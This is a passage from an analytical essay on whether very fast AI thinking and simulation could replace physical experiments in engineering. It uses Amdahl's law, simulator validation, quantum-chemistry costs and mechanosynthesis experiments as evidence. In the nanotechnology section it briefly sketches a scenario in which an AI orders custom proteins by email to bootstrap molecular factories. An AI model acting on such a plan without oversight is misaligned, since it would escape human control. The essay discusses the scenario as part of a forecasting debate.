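# Can fast simulation let AI systems out-innovate human engineers?

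## The claim that fast thinking and simulation can replace experiments

Engineers find out whether a design works by calculating how it should behave, today mostly with computer programs called simulators, and by building and testing it. The second way usually takes longer and costs more. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a machine that thinks thousands or millions of times faster than a person could do nearly all of its engineering by thought and simulation, and so produce within weeks technology that would take human engineers decades. Others answer that simulators leave things out, that people need experimental results to make good ones, and that faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. Forecasts of how abruptly advanced AI could change the world depend a good deal on who is right.

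### Drexler's argument

K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, made the optimistic case in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* (1986). He first compared the speeds of brains and electronics. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, while experimental electronic switches of the 1980s responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler called the comparison crude, but used the smaller ratio to conclude that an electronic device with the structure of a brain would think about a million times as fast as a brain.

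He then described the machine as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels, that would draw fifteen megawatts and heat three tons of water a minute. Every ten seconds it would complete as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. The arithmetic is correct, since ten seconds times a million is about 2,800 hours, or some 350 working days. Cables would link the block to other AI systems, to separate "engineering simulators", and to machines that build designs for final testing.

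Drexler accepted that experiments would slow such a system, "but not so much as one might expect", for two reasons. First, he thought designers would need fewer experiments. Engineers experiment so much today because bulk materials are hard to predict. Nobody can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after being forged and bent ten million times, because tiny cracks weaken the metal, and where they form depends on the details of processing. Drexler expected future engineers to use assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom to exact specifications. With parts that precise, he thought, designers would experiment only where an experiment was quicker or cheaper than a calculation or, more rarely, where basic knowledge was missing. Second, he expected assemblers to speed up the remaining experiments. They could build cell-sized apparatus in minutes, and a designer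 could run a million ordinary experiments at once.

Both reasons depend on the technology that the fast engineer is supposed to invent. The sapphire block does too, because Drexler described it as built by assemblers. An AI that started from the factories and laboratories of 1986, or of today, would work with ordinary alloys, and Drexler's own remarks about cracks explain why it would have to test them. He did expect earlier, slower design programs, together with molecular simulation software, to help engineers build the first assemblers, but there is a long dispute over molecular machines about whether calculation could get them that far.

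### Fast thinking and fast simulation

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the argument more closely to simulation in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that in animal evolution the world acts as its own simulator, because natural selection tries a variant by letting it live or die. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the other animals. He was less impressed by speed alone, calling a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman" and asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

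The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the fast mind its usual name, speed superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, following Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it as a mind that has ordinary human abilities but works far faster. In Bostrom's examples, which a blogger reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds*, a copy of a human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To that mind, a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought such a mind might cope with its slow surroundings by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

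A simulator runs on its own hardware, which does not get faster when the thinker does. Suppose a simulation of a jet engine occupies a supercomputer for one day. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience that day as 2.7 years, and a mind running at a million times human speed would experience it as about 2,700 years. Drexler's picture, in which data cables connect the mind to the simulators, already contained this difficulty, though he did not dwell on it.

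The thinker could shorten the wait by writing better software. The philosopher and computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg reports in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that better algorithms have often brought 50% to 100% as much improvement as better hardware. More processors also help, but only when a calculation can be split into parts that run at the same time. Many simulations advance in time steps, and each step must be computed before the next, as in Sandberg's example of calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another. The longest chain of steps that must run in order is the calculation's critical path, and no number of processors can deliver the answer before that chain is finished.

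### What a simulator needs from the world

Most of the dispute is about whether a simulation's answer is right. A simulator is a program that computes how a physical system would behave. To find how far a footbridge sags under a crowd, it might treat the bridge as several thousand small pieces of deck and cable, each with a weight and a stiffness, and solve the equations of mechanics that connect them. The engineer who sets this up leaves out a great deal. She ignores the paint, perhaps treats the crowd as a static weight, and assumes that the welds are sound. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the word "abstraction" for such choices about what to simplify, emphasize or discard. Fidelity means how closely the output matches the real bridge in the respects that matter to the design, so one program can have high fidelity for sagging and low fidelity for swaying.

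Engineers normally take the stiffness of a bridge's steel from a table of measurements. A first-principles calculation would instead derive it from the basic laws that govern electrons and atomic nuclei, without fitting any number to experiments on steel. Physicists can do this for a small, regular crystal but not for every atom in a bridge, so bridge engineers depend on measured values and simplified equations.

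Engineers check a simulator in two separate steps, verification and validation. The National Academies' *Verification* defines verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of its mathematical model. For the bridge, one could simulate a plain beam and compare the result with the exact formula in textbooks. Validation is determining how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. NAFEMS's *What is Verification and Validation?*, a short guide from an association for engineering simulation, assigns verification to mathematics and validation to physics. Trucano and Hirsch, writing with a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories, define validation as comparison with experimental data, such as the measured sag of the bridge with lorries parked on it. A very fast thinker could therefore do verification by computation alone, but it would need measurements,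 new or old, for validation.

Validating a simulator also takes enough real measurements. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* gives the example of next-day temperature forecasts for Norman, Oklahoma. Ninety percent of the actual daily highs fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast, which draws on computational models, and within 14°F of a forecast that tomorrow would be like today. That comparison is easy to make because every day provides another forecast and another measurement, whereas a new type of bridge provides its first full-scale measurement when the public walks onto it. Validation also covers only the range of conditions in which somebody has checked the simulator. NASA wrote the first version of its standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Engineers had judged the damage from a piece of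 foam with the help of a program that had only been checked against much smaller fragments.

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces measured results. If the real bridge swings for longer than the simulated one, the engineer lowers the damping (the rate at which a structure loses the energy of its vibrations) until the two agree. A surrogate model is a fast approximation, usually a neural network, trained on the output of a slower simulator. After training on thousands of slow runs with different spans and cables, it can estimate the sag of a new design almost at once. This removes much of the waiting described above, but it adds no knowledge of real bridges, and the surrogate copies whatever errors the slow simulator has.

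London's Millennium Bridge illustrates these distinctions. The footbridge opened on 10 June 2000, and with as many as 2,000 people on it at a time it swayed sideways so much that walkers had trouble keeping their balance. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* reports that it closed two days later. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe the research that followed, and the equipment engineers added to control the vibrations, in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001). The swaying came from feedback between the walkers and the bridge. When the deck moves a little, walkers change how they step, and their altered steps push the deck further. Many other bridges would move in the same way under a similar crowd, according to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*.

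The sway of the London Millennium Bridge is a case of unmodelled physics, an effect that occurs in the real system but is missing from the simulator. If a program treats the crowd as a load that does not react, it will not show the deck swaying, even with a finer grid, a faster computer or a century of subjective thought about the same equations. Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, points to a 1993 paper that described sideways vibration caused by pedestrians on a bridge of similar size, and says that the phenomenon was documented but not well known. A designer who had read everything might have caught it. The explanation was still unsettled when engineers cured the sway with 91 dampers. The Independent later reported that John Macdonald of Bristol University had traced the wobble to the small sideways adjustments people make to keep their balance, whereas earlier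 accounts had blamed walkers for falling into step.

### The case for experiments, and the reply

*Thinkism*, a 2008 essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticizes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which Kelly calls "thinkism." He was responding to a scenario in which a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts for a first nanomachine by courier. Kelly argued that nobody could discover how a cell ages, or how to build a fusion reactor, just by thinking about the existing literature, because it lacks the necessary data. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he argued, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that simulation does not avoid this problem. People can speed up a model of a cell, he wrote, but "the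 testing, vetting and proving of those models" must proceed at the speed of real cells.

Kelly makes two independent claims here. The first, that the missing data have to come from the world, is hard to deny. The second is that getting them takes a more or less fixed amount of calendar time. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to him, disputes the second claim. Researchers can run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many in parallel, or choose better ones, and drug companies already use robots to test large numbers of compounds side by side. The post suggests that a higher intelligence might get from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to find, but it offers no argument for this guess. Its historical example is more modest. It estimates that innovation during the Second World War ran at perhaps three or four times its earlier rate, based on a count it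 acknowledges is subjective.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee focused on simulators themselves in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an essay for his newsletter Understanding AI. He was answering a reader, Isaac King, who argued that chess programs became superhuman by playing against themselves and that, since the physical world also follows rules, an AI could practise engineering in a simulated world in the same way. Lee replied that a program that wins at chess on a computer has won real chess, whereas a program that designs a good simulated rocket has solved a different and probably easier problem than designing a real one. The same reply applies to Drexler, whose model was EURISKO, a program that designed winning fleets for a war game. He expected its successors to evolve passenger jets in the same way, but a flight simulator's equations only approximate how air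 behaves, whereas a war game is completely defined by its rules.

Lee says a better approximation would come from data, and gives the self-driving taxi company Waymo as an example. By 2021 Waymo's software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, and the company used the real miles to check and improve the simulator. Lee goes further with the example of a rocket, which nobody can simulate atom by atom. The programmer has to decide what to leave out, and she can only decide well if she already knows how rockets fail. For example, fuel may slosh in its tank and throw the rocket off course. An engineer who knows about sloshing can put it into the simulator, but by then she can also design the tank to prevent it. The failures that matter most are those nobody has thought of, so engineers can neither design against them nor include them in the simulator.

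A reader might reasonably object that the Waymo figures do not entirely favor Lee's position, because each real mile supported a thousand simulated ones.

Building a simulator takes real data, but the simulator can then replace a lot of real testing, at least for situations like those the company's cars have already met.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book warning of superhuman AI. They concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, but they argue that thought can substitute for experiments. A better thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many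 rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one whose results only a very patient analyst could disentangle. Sometimes it can skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical case is general relativity. Astronomers first tested Einstein's theory on new data during the 1919 eclipse, by measuring how the sun bends starlight, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse. The example shows how much a good theorist can learn from old data, but it is less relevant to engineering, where a product has to work in thousands of particulars at once and the behavior of cracks, welds and pedestrians does not follow from one principle. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished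 two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan after its researchers improved their methods and equipment. That is about 15 percent faster than planned, although most of the mapping happened in the final two years. The Millennium Bridge also gives their argument some support, since the warning was published seven years before the bridge opened.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing helps to locate the disagreement. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned the gain from adding processors to a computer, holds that speeding up one part of a process leaves the whole limited by the parts that stay slow. Sandberg traces it to the critical path. Applied to research, let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, so that 1 − *p* goes on experiments, and let *s* be the factor by which thought speeds up. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*)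 + *p*/*s*, and the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same rule with a shopping trip that takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes, a speed-up of 2.5. For a thinker a thousand times as fast as a person, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2 if half the project was thinking, and about 10 if nine tenths was. Even faster thinking would add little, because S can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

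So far the formula assumes that the fast thinker runs the same experiments as everyone else. To allow for the reply, let *k* be the factor by which it cuts the time spent on experiments, whether by skipping them, combining them or running them faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Cut in experiment time (k) | Speed-up if thought is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if thought is 1,000,000 times faster |
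|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 526 | 999 |

When *p* is 0.9 and *k* is 5, making thought a thousand times faster, from the third column to the fourth, raises the result only from 48 to 50. Raising *k* from 5 to 100 increases the result more than tenfold.

Some of the disagreement is over *p*. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation, which implies a high *p*. Kelly suspected that thinking is only a small part of science. The larger disagreement is over *k*. Kelly's examples of cells and colliders imply a *k* not far above 1. If Lee is right, a simulator can raise *k* only after someone has collected the data behind it. Drexler expected technology to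 advance at a pace set by minds a million times faster than a brain. With *p* at 0.9, even half that pace requires a *k* of about 90,000.

The formula simplifies by treating thinking and testing as sequential, although they overlap in real projects. It also treats *k* and *s* as independent, but the reply depends on a mind using spare thought to avoid experiments. Finally, it omits simulation, which is neither thought nor experiment and runs at its own speed. Suppose a project spends 60 percent of its time on thinking, 30 percent on waiting for simulators and 10 percent on experiments. If thought becomes a thousand times faster, simulation ten times faster and experiments five times shorter, the whole project becomes about 20 times faster. Counting the simulator's time as thought would have given 48.

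The value of *k* varies across engineering. It should be high where the physics is well known and the parts are uniform, and low where materials vary or nobody has yet seen how the product fails. If Drexler was right about precise parts, *k* should be highest for machines built atom by atom.

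## Molecular machines designed by calculation alone

Machines built atom by atom would have the uniform parts that Drexler wanted, and physicists know the laws that govern atoms and electrons under everyday conditions. Some writers therefore expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to design a nanoscale factory by calculation and get a working one after few or no experiments.

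Eliezer Yudkowsky has sketched how an AI could begin building molecular machines. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and somebody mixes the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble themselves into a crude first factory. That factory builds a second one out of tougher materials. The project might take weeks if each stage works within a few attempts, but it could take years or decades if the AI has to make thousands of attempts and find out in a laboratory why each one failed.

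The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), accepts that physical law permits such factories, but points out that we can infer little from this about how soon anyone will have them. He guessed that people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way since 1986, and that one to three centuries remained. His guess assumes that progress continues at the human pace, which Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to change.

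### Why known laws do not give cheap predictions

Nearly all of chemistry follows from the Schrödinger equation, which dates from 1926. For a molecule or crystal with N electrons and fixed atomic nuclei, it reads

HΨ = EΨ, where H = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ V(rᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|

Here E is the energy of the system. Ψ, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons, and the square of that number gives the arrangement's probability. The first term in H covers the motion of the electrons, the second their attraction to the nuclei, and the third their repulsion from one another. Because of the repulsion, each electron's behaviour depends on where all the others are, so one cannot solve the equation for each electron separately, and Ψ has to cover every combination of positions at once.

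The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Suppose a programmer divides space into ten points along each of its three directions, which gives each electron a thousand possible positions. N electrons then have 10^(3N) combinations. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and so 10^84 combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The program would need to store a number for each combination before it began to solve anything. A bigger computer hardly helps, because each extra electron multiplies the memory needed by a thousand. A machine with a million times the memory could handle only two more electrons.

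Physicists use approximations instead, and the most popular is density functional theory (DFT). Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the lowest energy of a system depends only on its electron density, that is, on how much electron charge there is at each point in space. On the programmer's grid, the density takes a thousand numbers, however many electrons there are. The energy is then

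E[n] = T[n] + ∫ V(r) n(r) dr + U[n] + Exc[n]

where n is the density, T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that have this density but do not repel each other, and U is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the cloud of charge. Exc, the exchange-correlation energy, is everything left over. The theory guarantees that an exact Exc exists, but nobody has a usable formula for it, so every practical DFT calculation relies on an approximate one. The simplest, the local density approximation or LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform sea of electrons.

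Physicists count density functional theory (DFT) as a first-principles method, but many common versions miss the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between neutral molecules that affects how a nanomachine's parts stick together and slide past each other. Chemists usually add this force with a separate correction term.

### The band-gap example

The band gap of a solid is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and how a transistor works. Designers of new semiconductors would like to predict it to within 1 percent, but LDA often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW is much more accurate because it treats the interaction between electrons more carefully, but it takes more computation.

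The computing time for an LDA calculation grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of electrons, and for a GW calculation as N⁴. Suppose that a computer with 128 processor cores takes one minute to run an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, counting only the outer electrons that take part in bonding. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the two methods differ only in the exponent. With ten times as many electrons, LDA then takes a thousand times as long and GW ten thousand times as long.

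| Outer electrons | LDA | GW | GW with a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years | 1 week |

Ten thousand outer electrons is not a large number. A cube of diamond with sides of about 2.4 nanometres contains that many.

A millionfold increase in computing power would cut 19,000 years to about a week if the software could use all the extra processors. The errors would stay the same, because the computer would be solving the same approximate equations. When Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested a careful version of GW in 2006, its band gaps differed from the measured values by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide.

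Theorists have since found a better approximation. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of GW with two of the best DFT formulas in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*. The simplest kind of GW was only slightly more accurate than those formulas, which are far better than LDA. A self-consistent kind, which repeats the calculation until the output agrees with the input, overestimated band gaps by about 15 percent. The researchers eliminated this overestimate by adding a term for the attraction between an excited electron and the vacancy it leaves behind. The results were then accurate enough for them to identify doubtful measurements.

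I think this supports the optimists more than anything in the cost table does, because a brilliant theorist might find such terms much sooner than people did.

A theorist still has to check that a new term helps, and Großmann and colleagues did so by comparing their results with measured band gaps. A band gap is also a property of an ideal crystal. A real block of silicon contains impurities, and no calculation can give its exact gap until somebody identifies them.

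*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern.net, disputes the broader inference that AI will be weak because the computation needed to solve some problems grows steeply with their size. Its main point is that the discouraging results of complexity theory usually concern exact answers to the worst cases of a general problem. An engineer can accept an approximate answer, specialise, or substitute an easier problem. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is very hard, yet by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. The comparison with chemistry is imperfect, because mathematicians can calculate a limit on the error in such a route, whereas chemists usually have no such limit for an approximate bond energy and learn the size of the error from a measurement or a much more demanding calculation.

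### The missing parts catalogue

Sceptics of one-shot nanotechnology worry about missing knowledge as well as cost. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have thoroughly measured how its chips behave. Nobody sells such well-measured parts for nanomachines, so a designer would have to make candidate molecules and observe how they bend, stick and react, then do the same for assemblies of several parts. Until robots could do this work, the AI would depend on human laboratories, which have to deal with late deliveries and contaminated samples.

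Some sceptics expect all this to take thirty years or more, based on a weak analogy with the time between the first aeroplane and mass production. Factories built some 200,000 aircraft for the First World War, which ended fifteen years after the Wright brothers first flew. The argument about missing parts is stronger, and an earlier attempt to build with diamond supports it.

In the early 2000s, two theorists who followed Drexler, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They wanted to develop mechanosynthesis, in which a tool presses molecules together at chosen positions instead of leaving them to collide at random in a liquid or gas. They planned to achieve programmable assembly, with many tools working in parallel, by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

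One of their designs was a tool tip made of small carbon cages, with two germanium atoms that held a pair of carbon atoms. The tip would press the pair onto a diamond surface and withdraw, leaving it there. DFT calculations predicted that the pair would bond to the surface readily, but that withdrawing the tip would take about 5 electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy of a strong chemical bond. Worse, the system would have a lower energy if the pair came away with the tip. In simulations of the withdrawal, the germanium tip left the carbon behind in one run out of five, and a version with silicon never did. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time. Nobody had done an experiment to determine which result was right.

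Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, took on the experiments in 2008. After ten months his group had only a few poor images of the diamond surface, and it switched to silicon. The problem was the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The theorists had calculated the energies of the reaction in detail, but the project stopped because of a problem their simulations did not cover.

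People disagree about whether a better thinker could have foreseen this. Some believe that ten thousand of the best engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think but a fixed supply of computing and no laboratory, might well design a working nanofactory. Others reply that a billion years of thought would not reveal how many fingers somebody is holding behind their back. Moriarty's experience falls between these views. He warned in 2004 that even the basic reaction would be close to impossible in practice, so a person with the right knowledge could predict serious trouble, but he had acquired that knowledge through many failed experiments.

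### What AlphaFold learned from

Yudkowsky's best-known reply is that today's arguments against designing nanomachines by thought would also have ruled out AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, determined by many weak forces that are nearly in balance. Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict this shape. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could do so for specially chosen proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements.

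AlphaFold is a good counterexample to arguments that rest only on the difficulty of exact calculation, because it predicts a protein's shape without solving the Schrödinger equation or simulating the chain as it folds. DeepMind trained its neural network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about five decades. The network also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, and the network uses regularities like this to predict the final shape directly.

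AlphaFold therefore spares biologists many new measurements only because other biologists had already made a very large number. Nobody has a similar archive of measurements for stiff, non-biological machine parts, which also have no evolutionary relatives to compare. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires more than predicting the shapes of proteins. To make proteins assemble themselves into a factory, the AI would have to predict how they bind to each other, move and respond to signals, and an error in one prediction would carry over into the next.

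### Machine-learned force fields

Researchers can create part of the missing archive by calculation. They run DFT on many atomic arrangements and train a neural network to predict the energy of each arrangement and the force on each atom. The trained network is called a machine-learned force field, and it is a surrogate model for atoms. Its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so it can handle systems far too large for DFT.

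A machine-learned force field's accuracy depends on its training data. A good one closely reproduces DFT, including its errors, for atomic arrangements like those it was trained on. Force fields sometimes work well beyond that range. One trained on crystals also gave good results for liquids and gases. Its developers could check this because reference data for liquids and gases already existed, but there is no such data for a molecular gear that nobody has made.

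Even with a force field that takes little compute, a simulation can take a long time. It has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because atoms vibrate so quickly. Following a machine part for one thousandth of a second takes a trillion steps, one after another. At ten thousand steps per second, that would take about three years.

Neural networks can also represent the wavefunction Ψ. DeepMind's FermiNet does this, adjusting the network to find the lowest energy it can, without needing measured data. No trial wavefunction can have an energy below the true minimum, so researchers can tell without an experiment that the lower of two computed energies is closer to the truth. A fast thinker could use such methods to check methods that need less computation, by calculation alone. But FermiNet and similar methods take a lot of computation, and researchers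 have applied them mostly to small molecules. Chemists also need differences between energies, such as the energy before and after a bond breaks, and lower computed energies don't guarantee a more accurate difference.

### Choosing parts that are easy to predict

A designer can search for the few molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict and build with those, so she doesn't have to predict every molecule. Yudkowsky makes this point about specially chosen proteins, and ordinary engineers do something similar. They cannot calculate the turbulence inside a water pipe, but they can design a pipe that delivers water regardless of the turbulence.

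The optimists have a real example in DNA. Its four bases pair according to simple rules, which researchers use to design strands that fold themselves into cubes, spheres and tiny flasks, without having to solve the Schrödinger equation for the whole structure. But these objects are much softer than the machines Drexler had in mind, so they don't show whether the same approach works for stiff parts.

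CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has begun to test this. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them, but experimenters often have little control over how the atoms at the tip are arranged. CBN inverts this setup by standing tall molecules on a silicon wafer and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule produces an image of the chip and can also exchange atoms with it, so the company calls the molecules tools.

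The first tool is a small cage of atoms on three legs. A germanium atom at the top of the cage holds a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. The experimenters work in a vacuum at four kelvin above absolute zero. They remove the iodine with a voltage, line up the tool with the chosen spot on the chip, and switch the voltage off. They then bring the chip closer in steps of 50 picometres, about a third of the length of a typical carbon-carbon bond, and take an image after each step until something has changed.

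Preparing the chip made a large difference. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and then removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted to place a pair of carbon atoms. The pair landed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also placed a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four atoms.

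Their calculations were less decisive than the experiment. When the chip pulls away, either the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, which leaves the carbon on the chip, or the bond between silicon and carbon breaks, which leaves it on the tool. Calculations on small stand-in molecules gave 5.200 eV for the germanium bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon bond. These values suggest that the silicon bond should break first, but in the experiment the germanium bond nearly always did. The two energies differ by only 0.061 eV, or about 1 percent, and chemists consider a calculation very accurate if its error is around 0.04 eV. A fuller simulation, which used DFT for the reacting atoms and a less computationally demanding method for their surroundings, did show the germanium bond breaking. But Cowie and colleagues published it together with the experiment, so it was not a blind prediction.

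*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) then showed how a designer can respond to such a close call. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. To make a tool that would only remove silicon, the team shortened the legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond holding the carbon pair to 5.488 eV. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin.

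By their figures, the new atom widened the gap between the competing carbon bonds from about 0.03 eV to 0.30 eV. An error of 0.1 eV could reverse the prediction at the smaller gap but not at the larger one. This strongly supports the idea of choosing predictable parts, and it suggests that a designer can use quite imperfect calculations if she avoids designs that depend on small energy differences. But the example covers only one reaction on one surface, and Blue and colleagues chose the new tool after seeing the old one fail. Both papers are preprints from a company with patents in the field, and the data behind the tool comparison are not public.

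### From reliable parts to a working machine

Another reply to the sceptics is that only the basic parts need long calculations. Once a designer understands a part, she can treat it as a block with known properties, as chip designers do with transistors. The cost table supports this as far as computing time goes. With a million times more computing, a GW calculation for a part with 1,000 outer electrons would take a minute, so a designer could examine half a million such parts in a year.

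However, a block keeps its properties only if neighbouring blocks don't disturb it. Freitas and Merkle calculated that two of their diamond tools would fuse if the tips met, and that a tip could tear hydrogen atoms off another tool. The same problem may have occurred in the CBN experiments. Cowie and colleagues turned a carbon pair into a chain of four in 45 of 49 attempts when its neighbour was another pair, but in 27 of 32 when its neighbour was already a chain. The difference could be chance, but one unwanted structure kept appearing in the attempts beside a chain, and both of the explanations they propose involve the carbon reacting with that chain. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues found that removing two atoms from neighbouring rows made the surface rearrange itself into a new pair of atoms. A designer could space her blocks further apart or cover them with unreactive atoms, but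 she would need to know how well that works.

Large structures also require much lower error rates. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, only about one in 1,400 sequences of 100 steps will finish without a mistake. Even the silicon-removing tool's perfect record of 163 successes is compatible with a failure rate of almost 2 percent. The longest sequence Blue and colleagues carried out removed about ten atoms. A nanofactory would presumably need millions of atoms or more, so it would have to detect and repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues took a small step toward this by using the tool to pick up a stray silicon atom that an earlier operation had left on the surface.

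The experimenters also look at the result after each approach, choose tools that have landed the right way up, and change their plans when something unexpected appears. This is very different from a factory that works from a design file at the first attempt, but AI could make the process much faster. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Such a system could try many more tools and surfaces than a human operator, and each result would improve the next calculation. In terms of Amdahl's law, *k* would rise mainly because the experiments ran faster, and the AI would still need a laboratory.

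## Aircraft design and the forecast that computers would replace wind tunnels

Aircraft designers have more than a century of measurements to work from, while designers of molecular machines have few. The equations for airflow date from the 1840s and are not in serious doubt at ordinary speeds. If simulation can replace experiments in any mature branch of engineering, aerodynamics is a likely one. In 1975, three NASA researchers predicted that computers would begin to replace wind tunnels within about ten years, and enough time has passed to check their forecast.

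### The forecast and its record

A wind tunnel blows air past a scale model mounted on instruments that measure the forces on it. The Wright brothers built one in 1901, and later generations of aircraft needed more and more tunnel time. In *Integrating Wind Tunnels and Computers*, a study for the US Air Force, Marschner and Young (1977) warned that new aircraft would arrive too late to be useful unless this growth stopped.

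In *Computers vs. Wind Tunnels for Aerodynamic Flow Simulations* (1975), Dean Chapman, Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote that they expected computers to begin supplanting wind tunnels in design work within a decade. Their reason was that wind tunnels have faults that are expensive to remove, while computers were limited mainly by speed and memory, both of which were improving quickly as the cost of a given calculation fell. A tunnel's walls and the strut that holds the model disturb the flow, and air moves differently around a small model than around a full-size aircraft. The forecast assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper and that approximations for turbulence would become good enough for designers. In a 1979 lecture, *Computational Aerodynamics Development and Outlook*, Chapman estimated how much computing the better methods would need and forecast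 breakthroughs up to the 1990s.

In 1983 the National Research Council published a more cautious forecast, *The Influence of Computational Fluid Dynamics on Experimental Aerospace Facilities*, from a committee that included Chapman. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the calculation of how air and other fluids flow. The committee expected computers to become about 30 times more cost-effective within 15 years and numerical methods about 30 times more efficient, which together would make a calculation about a thousand times cheaper. It still concluded that there would be "no appreciable reductions in testing" over the same period.

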